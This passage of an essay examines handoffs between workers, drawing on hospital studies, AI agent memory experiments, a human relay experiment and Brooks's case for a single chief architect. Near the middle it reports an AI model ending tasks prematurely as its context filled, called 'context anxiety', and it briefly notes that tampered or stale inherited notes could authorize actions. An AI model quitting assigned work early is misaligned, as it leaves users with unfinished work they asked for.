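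A widely used format called I-PASS covers most of this. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver, meaning the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, checked written handoffs for nine items, including allergies, medications and the patient's wishes about resuscitation. Test results and vital signs had to have dates, so that nobody would mistake yesterday's temperature for tonight's. A to-do list that said there was nothing to do also counted, because a blank could mean either that nothing was pending or that the doctor had forgotten to fill it in.

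The doctor's reasons for choosing a treatment had no heading of their own. They would normally go in the patient summary, but a summary counted as complete if it had any three of five parts, such as the events before admission and the active plans. A handoff could therefore pass the check without giving those reasons.

Information can get lost even when the outgoing doctor knows it and wants to pass it on. In a project described in a press release by the Joint Commission Center for Transforming Healthcare (2010), part of the organization that accredits many American hospitals, ten hospitals and health systems found that more than 37 percent of their handoffs were too poor for the receiver to care for the patient safely. Receivers complained of incomplete information and of having no chance to discuss it, and sometimes no handoff took place. Senders complained of delays and of colleagues too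 busy to take a report.

*Structured Patient Handoff*, from the malpractice insurer CRICO, notes that handoffs often omit the severity of the illness and the contingency plan. Both are judgments about what might happen next, so the incoming doctor can't look them up in the test results. These gaps are more dangerous at night. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* notes that a night doctor looks after more patients, knows few of them and has less supervision.

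### The I-PASS study

Starmer and colleagues introduced I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada between 2011 and 2013. At each hospital they counted errors for six months, took six months to introduce the format, then counted again for six months at the same time of year. Nurses searched the medical records and collected reports from staff. Two doctors classified each incident without knowing which period it came from.

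The study covered 10,740 admissions, and errors fell by 23 percent:

| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Injuries caused by errors | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Injuries from care without an error | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Diagnostic errors | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

The small declines in medication errors and in injuries not caused by an error could easily be due to chance. Medication errors were the most common kind both before and after, but they fell so little that most of the benefit came from fewer errors of other kinds.

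Doctors spent an average of 2.5 minutes per patient on the spoken part of the new handoffs, compared with 2.4 minutes before. They also had to learn the format in a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-playing, and senior doctors watched their handoffs and gave feedback.

The benefit varied between hospitals. If every hospital had kept its original error rate, there would have been about 279 more errors in the second period. About two-thirds of these avoided errors were at the two hospitals that started with more than 50 errors per 100 admissions. Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but three had no statistically significant change in their error rate, and at two of those it rose slightly. Better handoffs were apparently not always enough to reduce errors.

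The researchers didn't randomly assign hospitals to use I-PASS, so other changes during those months may have helped. The nurses who looked for incidents also knew whether the hospital had adopted the program, which could have affected what they found. Errors in taking histories and examining patients fell from 43 to zero, a drop so complete that it might partly reflect a change in how people recorded them.

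The program probably did prevent errors, though the true reduction could be smaller than 23 percent. Injuries that better handoffs could not have prevented hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the patients were healthier or the nurses less thorough. The hospitals also started in three waves, so a single outside event is an unlikely explanation. The study can't separate the effect of the format from that of the training and feedback.

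Later studies have found improvements in handoffs more consistently than improvements in patients' health. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 written handoffs. Eight of nine items had improved, and at 18 months the doctors were still following the I-PASS format well. But outcomes such as readmissions and urinary infections did not change significantly. Such outcomes have many causes, so a study of this size could miss a modest benefit.

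*Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* reports improvements in every part of the handoff in Sudan, where the health system has supply shortages and fragmented records. Most of the early evidence comes from doctors in training, and *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* says researchers still need to study how well the format lasts among more experienced doctors.

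### Changing the anesthesiologist during surgery

An anesthesiologist keeps a patient unconscious and stable during an operation and sometimes hands over to a colleague partway through. Researchers can compare operations that had a handoff with operations that didn't, which is closer to the choice between splitting work and leaving it with one worker.

The largest study covered 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario. Becker's ASC's *Anesthesia care handover during surgery linked to worse outcomes* reports that 44 percent of patients whose anesthesiologist handed over completely died, returned to the hospital or suffered a major complication within 30 days, compared with 29 percent of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients and their operations, the gap shrank from about 14 percentage points to about 7.

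The adjustment matters because handoffs don't happen at random. In Ontario, operations with a handoff averaged 321 minutes, compared with 199 for the rest, and were more often urgent. An operation that goes wrong takes longer, so it is more likely to run past the end of somebody's shift.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 operations go smoothly and 100 are difficult. A tenth of the smooth operations and half of the difficult ones include a handoff. Patients do badly after 20 percent of smooth operations and 60 percent of difficult ones, with or without a handoff. Then 48 of the 140 patients with a handoff do badly (34 percent), compared with 192 of the 860 without one (22 percent). Handoffs look harmful in these figures only because they are more common in difficult operations.

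Researchers can adjust for this only if their data show which operations were difficult. In Saager and colleagues' *Intraoperative Transitions of Anesthesia Care*, 9.4 percent of patients who kept the same senior anesthesiologist throughout died or had a major complication, compared with 13.9 percent of those with one change and 21.5 percent of those with three or more. Before adjustment, the odds of a bad outcome were about 56 percent higher with one change than with none. After adjustment, each change raised the odds by only 7 percent.

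A randomized trial avoids much of this problem. Meersch, Weiss and colleagues (2022) ran one, HandiCAP, at 12 German centers and reported it in *Effect of intraoperative handovers of anesthesia care on mortality*. They assigned 1,817 patients, nearly all with severe illnesses, either to have a complete handoff during surgery or to keep the same anesthesiologist. Within 30 days, 30 percent of the patients with a handoff had died, returned to the hospital or had a serious complication, compared with 33 percent of those without one.

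The difference in the trial could be due to chance, since its results are compatible with anything from 6.8 percentage points fewer bad outcomes after a handoff to 1.9 points more. The adjusted estimate from Ontario was 6.8 points more, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 9.1. These ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain why the studies disagree. Either the adjustment in Ontario missed important differences between operations, or the handoffs took place under different conditions in the two studies.

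None of the hospitals in the German study used a standardized handoff protocol, so a good protocol doesn't explain the result. In a talk summarized by Rethinking Clinical Trials, the lead researcher, Melanie Meersch-Dini, said the team told staff what information to pass on but let them do it in their usual way. This instruction may have helped, since specifying what to pass on is a large part of what a protocol does.

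German operating rooms also have a senior anesthesiologist who supervises three or four rooms, so someone who already knows about the patient may still be there after a handoff. A comparison of anesthesiologists can hide this continuity. The Ontario study looked at one physician replacing another, in a system where an anesthesiologist typically cares for one patient directly. The German trial also excluded nights and weekends, when tired staff might omit more information from a handoff.

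In their review *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026) combined 13 observational studies with HandiCAP and concluded that handoffs are generally associated with more deaths and complications. They give a relative risk of 1.44 for the combined outcome of death or complications. That figure is hard to reconcile with their own list of adjusted results, where six of the eight studies behind it have main estimates between about 0.9 and 1.1, three of them below 1. HandiCAP is better evidence on whether an ordinary daytime handoff does harm, and it suggests the average harm is small or absent.

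This average includes any benefit from replacing a tired anesthesiologist, so information could still have been lost in many of the German handoffs if the replacements were alert enough to make up for it.

### Tired doctors or more handoffs

Shorter shifts mean more handoffs but less tired doctors. To see how the two effects interact, suppose that a doctor's errors per hour rise by a for every hour already worked, and that each handoff causes c errors. Over a shift of h hours, the average number of errors per hour is

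ah/2 + c/h,

which is lowest when h = √(2c/a). If better handoffs cut c in half, the best shift becomes about 29 percent shorter. A hospital whose best shift was 24 hours could then do better with 17. Real errors surely don't follow such a tidy formula, but it shows why the best length of an episode depends on the quality of the handoff.

In 2011, the organization that accredits American medical training programs banned shifts of more than 16 hours for first-year doctors, and in 2017 it allowed shifts of 24 to 28 hours again. The change followed FIRST, a large randomized trial that found the limit made no difference to deaths or serious complications among surgical patients. Another trial, iCOMPARE, also found no change in deaths among medical patients. Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020), in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, recount this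 history and argue that iCOMPARE was too small to settle the matter. They add that neither trial specified how hospitals should reorganize the work.

Their own trial, ROSTERS, tested shorter shifts for residents, who are doctors still in training, in six intensive care units for children. Each unit spent eight months with shifts of 24 hours or more and eight months with shifts of at most 16 hours, in random order. Observers followed the residents around the clock.

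The shorter shifts let residents sleep more, about 53 hours a week instead of 49. But residents on the shorter shifts made 97.1 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 79.0 on the long shifts. After adjustment, the rate of serious errors was 53 percent higher on the shorter shifts.

More handoffs don't seem enough to explain this. The number of patients handed over each evening rose in all six units, but errors rose in only three. They stayed about the same in two and fell by roughly three-quarters in the sixth. In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, shorter shifts reduced errors even though there were more handoffs.

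Workload is a more plausible explanation. In the earlier trial, the hospital added a fourth resident to the usual three when it shortened the shifts, so each resident's workload stayed the same. In ROSTERS, the average number of patients per resident rose from 6.7 to 8.8. Errors increased in the three units where residents already had the most patients, and decreased in the unit where they had the fewest. Errors by other staff also rose, from about 53 to 84 per 1,000 patient-days, although the trial was about the residents' shifts. That rise is consistent with a shortage of doctors, though a poor handoff can also mislead a nurse.

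The statistics don't show how much of the increase came from workload. Shorter shifts appeared to cut errors by 46 percent when Landrigan and colleagues adjusted for the exact number of patients per resident, but to raise them by 32 percent when they grouped the same numbers into thirds. They call these results exploratory. The trial gives little reason to blame handoffs for most of the harm, but it shows that splitting work into shorter episodes can increase errors if nobody adds staff to cover them.

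### Where the 80 percent figure comes from

People often claim that handoffs cause 80 percent of serious medical errors. If this were true, transferring care from one worker to another would be by far the most dangerous part of medicine.

The 2010 press release from the Joint Commission Center for Transforming Healthcare gives an estimate, without a source, that 80 percent of serious errors "involve" miscommunication during a handoff. A few months later, Relias Media's *Tackling hand-off communications* quoted the project's leader, Klaus Nether, who supported the figure by citing the Joint Commission's database of the most serious incidents. But according to Nether, the database lists communication breakdowns as a leading cause. That category covers much more than handoffs and doesn't establish the 80 percent figure.

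Later writers stated the claim more strongly. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine* says that poor handoffs are "responsible for" 80 percent of serious errors. Other figures measure different things. The Joint Commission's *Reducing Handoff Communication Failures and Inequities in Healthcare* (2024), for example, says that an estimated 67 percent of communication errors, not of all medical errors, relate to handoffs.

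Clapper and Ching looked for evidence that most medical errors come from poor communication. According to AHRQ PSNet's summary of their review, *Debunking the myth that the majority of medical errors are attributed to* (2019), communication errors were common in only 3 of 42 articles, while mistaken actions and failures to act were more frequent. But these categories can overlap. A night doctor may fail to order a test because no one mentioned it at the handoff, so the review doesn't show that handoffs are unimportant.

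Malpractice claims allow a more direct estimate. Humphrey, Sundberg and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency and Nature of Communication and Handoff Failures in Medical Malpractice Claims*, reviewed a random sample of claims from 2001 to 2011. Business Wire's *Journal of Patient Safety Study Shows I-PASS Can Significantly Decrease Likelihood* reports that communication had failed in almost half of the 498 claims and that 40 percent of those failures involved a handoff. About one claim in five therefore included a communication failure during a handoff.

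CRICO's *Improving Patient Handoffs Helps Reduce Malpractice Claims* (2022) adds that a handoff tool would probably have prevented 77 percent of the handoff cases, or about 15 percent of all the claims. This is a hindsight judgment, and one of the researchers also helped lead the I-PASS study. Patients who sue also differ from patients in general. Still, the one-in-five figure is better supported than the 80 percent figure, and it is large enough to make handoffs worth improving.

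### A second look

A new doctor sometimes notices what the first one missed. The outgoing doctor may have settled on a diagnosis early and stopped questioning it, while the incoming doctor has to understand the case from the beginning. Veeva's *impact of an anesthesia care handover checklist on adverse perioperative outcome*, which describes a planned trial, calls this possible benefit a "second man" effect. *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications* also suggests a better-rested replacement may be more alert.

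The direct evidence is limited. Zou and colleagues list a study of 140,754 operations at one American hospital that examined both complete handoffs and breaks, in which a colleague takes over temporarily and the first person returns. Patients whose anesthesia provider took a break had about 7 percent lower odds of death or a major complication, while complete handoffs made no clear difference. Breaks may have had better results because they bring in a second person without losing the first one's knowledge. But staff may also be more willing to take breaks when an operation is going well.

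Fresh eyes can also make things worse, as they did when the worker removed the sixty-second wait. An incoming worker needs some idea of the reasons for an earlier decision to challenge it usefully. In I-PASS, the receiver repeats the main points aloud. This gives the receiver a chance to question the plan, since a doctor who has to explain it may notice that part of it makes no sense.

### How a patient differs from a program

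The hospital studies suggest that when people know in advance what kinds of information the next worker will need, a structured handoff can preserve some information that would otherwise be lost, without taking much longer than an unstructured one. They don't show that it preserves everything, because errors remained common after I-PASS and many were unrelated to handoffs.

I-PASS also combines a written record with a conversation, in which the outgoing doctor can answer questions. A worker on a bounded task, such as an AI agent in a single session, has stopped by the time the next worker starts. The shop could imitate the conversation by letting episodes overlap. Before the January job ended, a second worker could read the notes and explain the refund code back to the first, who might then realize that the notes never mentioned the bank.

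A doctor with poor notes can recover much of the missing information by examining the patient, repeating a test or asking a nurse. The average stay in the I-PASS study was about five days, so the people who knew the patient were usually still around. The worker in September could also examine the program, for hours if necessary, but could not learn the bank's rule from the code or the tests.

Patients also resemble one another more than design projects do. Hospitals have treated enough people to know that allergies and pending tests matter, so a form can have a space for each. A form for the refund code could have had a space for each bank's special rules only if somebody had already known they would matter. In research or in the design of something new, finding out what later workers will need to know is often part of the work.

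## How well AI agents carry context from one session to the next

An AI agent that takes over a project often has only the files that earlier sessions left behind, whereas nurses and colleagues can fill gaps in a night doctor's notes. But the agent can read those files far faster than a person could, and researchers can repeat the same handoff many times to measure what gets lost.

### Why sessions end

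A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so it doesn't learn on the job as an employee would. Its information about the current project is in the context window, which holds its instructions, the code it has read, its test results and its own earlier messages. When the window fills up, the program running the agent has to remove something. A new session starts with only what that program puts in the window.

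Problems can start well before the context window is full. To produce each new piece of text, a model gives every earlier piece a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the sentence about the bank's refund rule gets 1,000 times as much weight as an ordinary sentence. Among 1,000 ordinary sentences, it gets half of the weight, but among 100,000 it gets about 1 percent. Real models calculate many such sets of weights and can learn to concentrate them, so the effect is weaker than in this simplified example. Still, Karimi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization*, describe a "coherence ceiling", where a long history makes a model's attention uneven and its long-range thinking worse.

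Developers also choose to build agents this way. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) observes that an agent usually resets after each task and loses what it learned, such as which tool results to trust and which approaches it gave up.

### Summaries, files and searches

The simplest remedy is compaction, in which the model replaces the older part of its history with a summary and continues in the same session. The risk of losing facts grows when the model later summarizes that summary. If a fact has a 95 percent chance of surviving each round, it has only about a 36 percent chance of surviving 20. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary can lose the exact date or identifier that a later action needs and still score well on general tests of recall.

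Another remedy is to keep progress files. VentureBeat describes a two-part system from Anthropic, in which one agent sets up the project and another does the coding over many sessions. According to AI Engineer (2026), which covers a talk by Anthropic staff, the first agent turns a vague request into a list of features, each marked as passing or failing its tests. It also creates a progress file, a script for starting the program, and a Git repository, which stores versions of the code that a later agent can compare or restore.

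Retrieval systems store the whole history outside the context window and search it for passages related to the current question. Nothing has to be discarded, but the agent has to know that there is something to look for. The worker on job 140 would have found the bank's rule only by searching the history for a reason for the sixty-second wait before deleting the wait.

Developers can also replace the agent with a new one that gets a summary of the work so far. Of these methods, this is the most similar to a series of bounded tasks.

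### Engram

Karimi and colleagues built a system called Engram that gives one research problem to a series of agents. Each agent starts with an empty context window, a description of the task and access to two stores. The archive holds all the earlier agents' code, logs and results. The research digest is a much shorter file where each agent, before stopping, records what it tried, what it learned, what failed and what its successor should do next. The series ends when the budget for experiments runs out.

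In the main test, the agents had to design a method for copying data from one cloud region to several others as cheaply as possible. The data can pass through other regions on the way, and with 71 regions there are far too many plans to check. The best human-designed method cost $626. Engram, using OpenAI's o3 model, averaged $662 over ten runs, and its best run cost $625.

The researchers also tested simpler arrangements on the same problem:

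| Arrangement | Average best cost |
|---|---|
| One agent in one continuous run | $902 |
| One agent that summarizes its older history | $765 |
| Successive agents that pass on only their best code | $700 |
| Full Engram, with digest and archive | $662 |

Starting fresh with the best code closed $202 of the $240 gap between the continuous run and Engram, so the code evidently carried much of the useful context by itself. Adding the written records cut the remaining excess over the human method about in half, from $74 to $36. Removing the digest hurt results more than removing the archive. The continuous agent did worse partly because it ran fewer useful experiments before it ran out of room, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of memory.

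In one run, an approach that raised the cost in one episode led to a lower cost in a later one. The agents had a method that cost $772. One of them then tried treating the whole problem as a mathematical optimization, and the cost rose to $1,104. Another agent continued with this approach, failed, and reported no opportunities for improvement. The next agent continued with a smaller version of the optimization and reached $644. A system that kept only the best-scoring code might have abandoned the idea at $1,104.

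Some of this patience came from instructions that people had written. The task description for that run recommended formulating an optimization and then approximating it. The agents' standing instructions also encouraged them to persist through difficult design choices, and performance fell when the researchers removed that advice. However, one Engram run reached $623 without the optimization hint. In that run's final code, the eighteenth agent noted that it had returned to the sixteenth agent's method because later changes had made that method worse.

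Engram beat the best human result on eight of nine problems. Its advantage over Glia, a system whose separate agents share nothing, depended on the problem. Engram's best average response time was 23.9 seconds when assigning requests to computers, compared with 25.7 for Glia. The two systems scored 0.721 and 0.719 at reordering database tables, so inherited notes made almost no difference on that problem.

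These results show that a chain of short sessions can outperform one long session. But the direct comparison with a continuous run covers only one problem, and o3 dates from 2025. Every problem also had an automatic score, so a new agent could quickly check whether an inherited idea worked, whereas the worker who removed the sixty-second wait had no such test.

### When a fresh start helps

A long conversation can hurt performance even when it contains all the necessary information. In 2025, Philippe Laban and colleagues split complete instructions for programming and other tasks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece at a time. Across 15 models, performance fell by an average of 39 percent. When all the pieces came in a single message, the models did about 95 percent as well as with the original instructions.

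The models tended to guess too early and then build on their mistakes. Repeating all the pieces at the end of the same conversation recovered only part of the loss, probably because the mistaken guesses were still in the context window. A new session that starts with everything in one message avoids those guesses, but somebody has to know what to include.

Anthropic found that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model would finish work too early as it approached what it estimated was the limit of its context window. The company's engineers called this "context anxiety." Compaction wasn't enough to fix it, so they restarted with fresh agents and used structured handoffs, which made the system slower and more complicated.

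When the engineers tried the same system with the next model, Opus 4.5, the habit had mostly disappeared. Anthropic wrote that the resets "had become dead weight", and the engineers went back to one continuous session with compaction. A later model, Opus 4.6, worked coherently on a music program for more than two hours without the one-feature-at-a-time stages that Opus 4.5 had needed. The program still had gaps, such as a record button that didn't record anything.

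These are engineers' observations, not controlled experiments. They fit Simon's story of the watchmakers, in which stable subassemblies save less time when phone calls interrupt the work less often. If longer sessions keep getting more reliable, there will be less reason to split work to improve performance, and the case for splitting it will depend more on safety.

### Finding the right passage and using it

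*AgentMemBench* (Cherif, 2026) compared five kinds of memory on 491 questions about earlier conversations. In the dataset where the answer was many sessions back, a system that searched by meaning found about 57 percent of the relevant passages in its top five results. Systems that relied on recent messages, summaries, web searches or a map of the people and things mentioned found 0.5 percent or less.

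Finding the passage was often not enough to answer correctly. Averaged over three datasets, the best system scored 0.156 out of 1 for matching the words of the correct answer. That measure penalizes wordy answers. Cherif also used a small model, with 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one would probably do better. The differences between kinds of memory are more informative than the low scores.

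In *MIRAGE*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can use the same evidence as a conversation continues. They showed seven models six items, such as charts and screenshots, and prepared 200 questions, half of which had no answer in the material. They saved the conversation at four points, three before compaction and one after, and asked each question in a fresh copy of the conversation from each point. The models had to identify the source as well as give the answer, because a model can guess correctly without finding the evidence.

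Late in the conversation but before compaction, requiring models to search their stored records helped them identify the right source if they used the search tool properly. After compaction, the same requirement made results worse. By then, the stored evidence had deteriorated, so more searching could not recover it. Developers who plan to rely on retrieval therefore need to save the original material before the agent starts summarizing.

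### Ten minutes each

In the closest experiment with people, which ran from September to November 2018, the research organization Ought asked programmers to solve mathematical puzzles in relay. One puzzle asked how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes to read the puzzle, the shared notes and the code, make some progress and write something for the next player. Ought wanted to know whether people could solve hard problems by splitting them into small parts that made sense on their own.

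The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four, spending 48 hours in total. One of the players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The average puzzle received 72 minutes, but 15 of the 40 had five turns or fewer, which is at most 50 minutes. Many might have remained unsolved even if one person had worked on each for the same amount of time. Ought didn't run a matched comparison and concluded only that relay was probably less efficient for inexperienced players.

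One player sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and needed the whole ten-minute turn to read it. If a puzzle needs 60 minutes of work and each player spends r minutes catching up, the relay needs 60/(10 − r) turns. That is 12 turns if catching up takes five minutes and 30 if it takes eight, and the relay never finishes if catching up takes all ten.

The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had defined a separate job. For example, one puzzle needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. Players also began labeling their notes to show what later players could skip, and some spent their turns tidying the document. So they were learning to hand off work, though few had much practice.

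In the longest relay, 41 players spent nearly seven hours on one puzzle without solving it. One wrong line of code stayed in the program to the end and probably contributed to the failure. To find it, a player had to understand both the puzzle and the program, which was hard to do in ten minutes. Better notes about the code's purpose might have helped, but players couldn't have passed on a warning about the error because none of them had noticed it.

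### Wentworth's objection and the replies

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, sees the relay as evidence against relying on people, or on AI systems that imitate them, to break hard problems into small parts. He grants that some work divides well, as assembly lines and competitive markets show. He also notes that a group of 100 can always match one person by letting one member do everything, so the question is whether the group can do as well when nobody takes on a large share.

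Wentworth adds that a method that divides everything can fail because of one indivisible part. If each of 200 parts independently has a 99 percent chance of being divisible, the chance that all of them are divisible is only about 13 percent. This is a serious problem for a scheme that limits every worker to ten minutes. Drexler's proposal is more flexible, because the shop could give an indivisible part to one worker for two weeks. The relay is therefore better evidence about very small pieces than about splitting work in general.

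Another researcher, Wei Dai, replied that human organizations may be a poor guide to AI. Economists attribute much of the cost of coordination to people's different interests, but copies of one AI system could share a goal and add coordinators cheaply. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups where about 20 people mostly shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems.

The relay gives Wentworth some support on this point. The volunteers had little to gain from misleading one another, and their difficulties seem to have come mainly from too little time and information. But AI agents can read ten pages in seconds, which removes the most obvious limit, reading time. Engram's agents also had 100 simulations to share and could test what they inherited. The relay is weaker evidence about agents with those advantages, though they could still inherit an error that their tests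 don't catch.

### What unwritten context is worth

In 2025, METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, gave outside contractors a few real issues from its own software projects. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on them as the staff who maintained the code. The success of AI agents fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers', so the agents resembled capable newcomers.

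If the same ratio applied to the shop, a one-hour repair for someone who knew the program would take a newcomer 5 to 18 hours, often more than the six-hour limit. A contractor who stayed would probably be faster on the second job. If the shop hired a different newcomer for each of its 200 jobs, it would pay for the same learning 200 times.

The ratio is best treated as a rough upper limit on the value of unwritten context. The contractors also had to read code and documents that the maintainers already knew, and they may have differed in skill. An AI agent can do that reading quickly, but it can't look up why the maintainers rejected another design if nobody recorded the reason. METR's comparison doesn't separate out the delay caused by such gaps. The sample was also small, so the range could be quite different for other projects.

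### Facts and judgment

The memory tests measure whether an agent can recover facts, such as a number in a chart or the name of a book. Notes can preserve these well if one agent saves the original and a later agent knows to search for it. Engram's digest also passes on judgments about which ideas are promising, but the final cost shows only that the notes helped as a whole. None of these experiments tested whether a new agent would act sensibly on a well-founded suspicion it was given, such as that the refund code will need rewriting soon.

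Agents may record few of the reasons for their decisions, even when a system has a place for them. *ESAA-Conversational* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes a log shared by coding agents from different companies. The system copies their visible conversations into the log automatically, but an agent has to choose to record a decision and the reason for it. Of the 570 entries in the log from the tool's own development, 562 were ordinary conversation, which leaves at most eight for decisions and tasks. The conversations may contain other reasons, but a later agent would have to find them.

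An agent has to guess what later sessions will need. Anthropic has introduced a process called dreaming to help Claude organize its memory and correct mistakes. Dreaming could improve badly organized notes, but it can't restore an observation that no session recorded.

Passing on more judgment isn't always better, because the judgment may be wrong. The Engram agent that found no opportunities for improvement was mistaken, and its successor was right to ignore it. In an experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, people took turns improving the design of a wheel, and some could pass on their theories of how it worked. Inherited theories seem to have discouraged people from experimenting. A judgment is therefore more useful when it comes with its evidence, so the next worker can check it.

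Detailed notes also weaken one of the safety advantages of short episodes. Ding and colleagues point out that when an agent resets completely, developers can check its current instructions and permissions without worrying about its past. Once it inherits notes, an old summary can override newer evidence, and a permission that should have expired can still authorize a payment. Someone who tampers with the notes in one session can affect another months later. For each new job, the shop would have to check the order and also who wrote each note and whether it still applied.

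## Whether a coherent design needs a single chief architect

Somebody had to choose a single date format for all three of the shop's workers, so better notes would not have produced one. Brooks (1975) gave the best-known argument for leaving such choices to one person in *The Mythical Man-Month*. He had managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers and then of their operating system, OS/360.

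He thought the most important quality of a large program was conceptual integrity, meaning that its design reflects one consistent set of ideas. He would rather leave out a good feature than include one that doesn't fit with the others.

### From one set of ideas to one mind

Features save users time, but users also spend time learning them and looking them up. They learn faster if every part of a program works the same way. Suppose the shop's refund screen asks staff to confirm an amount before sending it, while the payment screen sends it at once and allows a minute to cancel. Either method is reasonable, but staff who have to remember which screen does which will make mistakes. Brooks concludes that a design must come from one mind, or from a very small number of minds that agree.

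The last step is the weakest, because the argument shows only that a design should look as if one person had made it. Brooks's own favorite example is Reims cathedral. Most European cathedrals mix styles because later builders tried to improve on earlier ones. At Reims, eight generations of builders followed the essentials of the first architect's plan and gave up some of their own ideas to do so. That architect, Jean d'Orbais, was dead for most of that time, so the plan and the builders' willingness to follow it must have kept the design coherent.

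One person also can't build a large system. Brooks therefore separates architecture, which is everything the user needs to know, from implementation, which is how the system works inside. A clock's architecture is its face, hands and winding knob. A child who has learned it can tell the time from a wristwatch or a church tower clock, even though their mechanisms differ. IBM's engineers built about nine quite different models of the System/360 computer to one architecture.

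Brooks also proposes organizing programmers into teams of ten, in which one lead programmer designs the team's whole part and the others support that person. A 200-person project then has only 20 designers who need to agree, which reduces the number of pairs who might disagree from 19,900 to 190. A system architect above them settles any remaining disagreements.

### What happened on OS/360

OS/360 needed written specifications before programmers could build it. The manager of architecture had ten good people and wanted ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. The manager of the control program had 150 people, who would otherwise have had little to do, and he promised to finish on time. Brooks gave the job to the larger team. They finished three months late, no sooner than the ten architects would have, and their specifications were much worse. Brooks estimates that the lack of conceptual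 integrity added a year to debugging. The finished system was late, used more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate.

The project also failed to weigh memory use against disk use across teams. Each team had a limit on how much main memory its code could use, but no limit on how often the code could read from disk. Teams that exceeded their memory limit split their code into pieces and loaded each piece from disk as needed. In an early simulation, one compiler processed only five program statements a minute. Charging teams for memory would have led to the same result unless they had also been charged for disk use.

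Brooks is judging his own decision, with no second OS/360 for comparison, and he admits that many factors contributed. The architecture manager's alternative was a large bounded task, in which a small group would deliver a stated result within ten months. OS/360 is therefore evidence for having a few people design the whole system before many people build it, but it doesn't show that those designers have to stay for the life of the system.

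In 1995 Brooks wrote that he was "more convinced than ever" of his view, according to Softpanorama's *Conceptual Integrity*. In *The Design of Design* (2010), he said that groups are good at finding out what users need, suggesting alternatives and reviewing a design, but he thought the central concept should come from one person or a pair working closely together. His evidence was mostly his own experience and a selection of admired designs. Such a selection can mislead because people forget the bad solo designs.

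### Evidence from other projects

Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe (1988) interviewed staff on 17 large projects for *A field study of the software design process for large systems*. Most of the systems were military and took hundreds of people five years or more, according to C2 Wiki's *Field Study Of The Software Design Process For Large Systems*. On many of the projects, one or two people, usually senior system engineers, took the main responsibility for the design. These exceptional designers understood both the computing and the work the system was for, and could explain each to people who knew only the other.

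Knowledge of the application was spread thinly among the staff, requirements changed and conflicted, and communication between groups kept breaking down. A few designers who understood the whole system mattered because they could make up for some of this. But people looking back on a project may give a memorable colleague too much credit, and interviews can't show how the same project would have gone without that person.

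In 2008, Nachiappan Nagappan and other Microsoft researchers studied a narrower question with better measurements. For each of 3,404 compiled files from Windows Vista, they counted the engineers who had edited it and those who had since left the company. They also measured how far up the management hierarchy they had to go to find one person whose staff had made at least three-quarters of the edits. They used eight such measures to predict which files would be failure-prone after release. About 86 percent of the files they flagged were failure-prone, and they caught 84 percent of all failure-prone files. Predictions based on how much the code had changed did somewhat worse, at about 79 and 80 percent.

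Christian Bird and colleagues followed this up in 2011 with a study of Windows Vista and Windows 7. They counted each component's minor contributors, people who had made less than 5 percent of its changes. In Vista, this number had a correlation of 0.86 with faults found before release. The relationship was much weaker for failures after the release of Windows 7. Matthieu Foucault and colleagues repeated the analysis on open-source Java projects and found only a weak relationship between ownership and faults.

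If the shop used a separate worker for each of its 200 jobs, each worker would make about half a percent of the changes, so the program would have 200 minor contributors and no major ones.

We can't conclude from these correlations that scattered ownership causes failures, because difficult components need more specialists and managers send extra people to components that are already in trouble. Bird and colleagues also found that a minor contributor to one component was often a major contributor to another that depended on it, so some of those small edits may have been made to get the two components to work together. Owning a component also differs from designing the whole system, since 3,404 files could each have an excellent owner and still all use different date formats.

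### Designs that copy the organization

In 1968 the programmer Melvin Conway argued that an organization will produce designs that copy its own communication structure, an idea that became known as Conway's law. In one of his examples, eight people had to write two compilers, programs that translate code into instructions for a machine. Five of them worked on the COBOL compiler, which ran in five phases, and three worked on the ALGOL compiler, which ran in three.

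Two parts can fit together only if their designers agree on how, so parts whose designers never talk will have either a very simple connection or a bad one. Alan MacCormack, John Rusnak and Carliss Baldwin tested this by pairing commercial programs with open-source programs that did similar jobs. In every pair, the program from the more loosely connected organization was more modular, meaning that a change to one part could affect fewer of the others. Organizations may also choose their structure to suit the product, so the product could be shaping the organization too.

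For the shop, Conway's law means that whoever writes the list of jobs is already designing the program. If refunds and payments are always separate jobs, they tend to become separate pieces of code, even where they should share a currency converter.

Drexler argued that a manager of many tasks needs little of the knowledge used in them. Stefano Brusoni, Andrea Prencipe and Keith Pavitt give a reason to doubt this in their 2001 study of aircraft engine makers. Engine control systems were changing from hydraulic and mechanical parts to digital electronics, and the makers bought much of this equipment from suppliers. Even so, they kept their own engineers and research in the technologies they were buying. Firms that keep this kind of knowledge about parts they don't make are called systems integrators.

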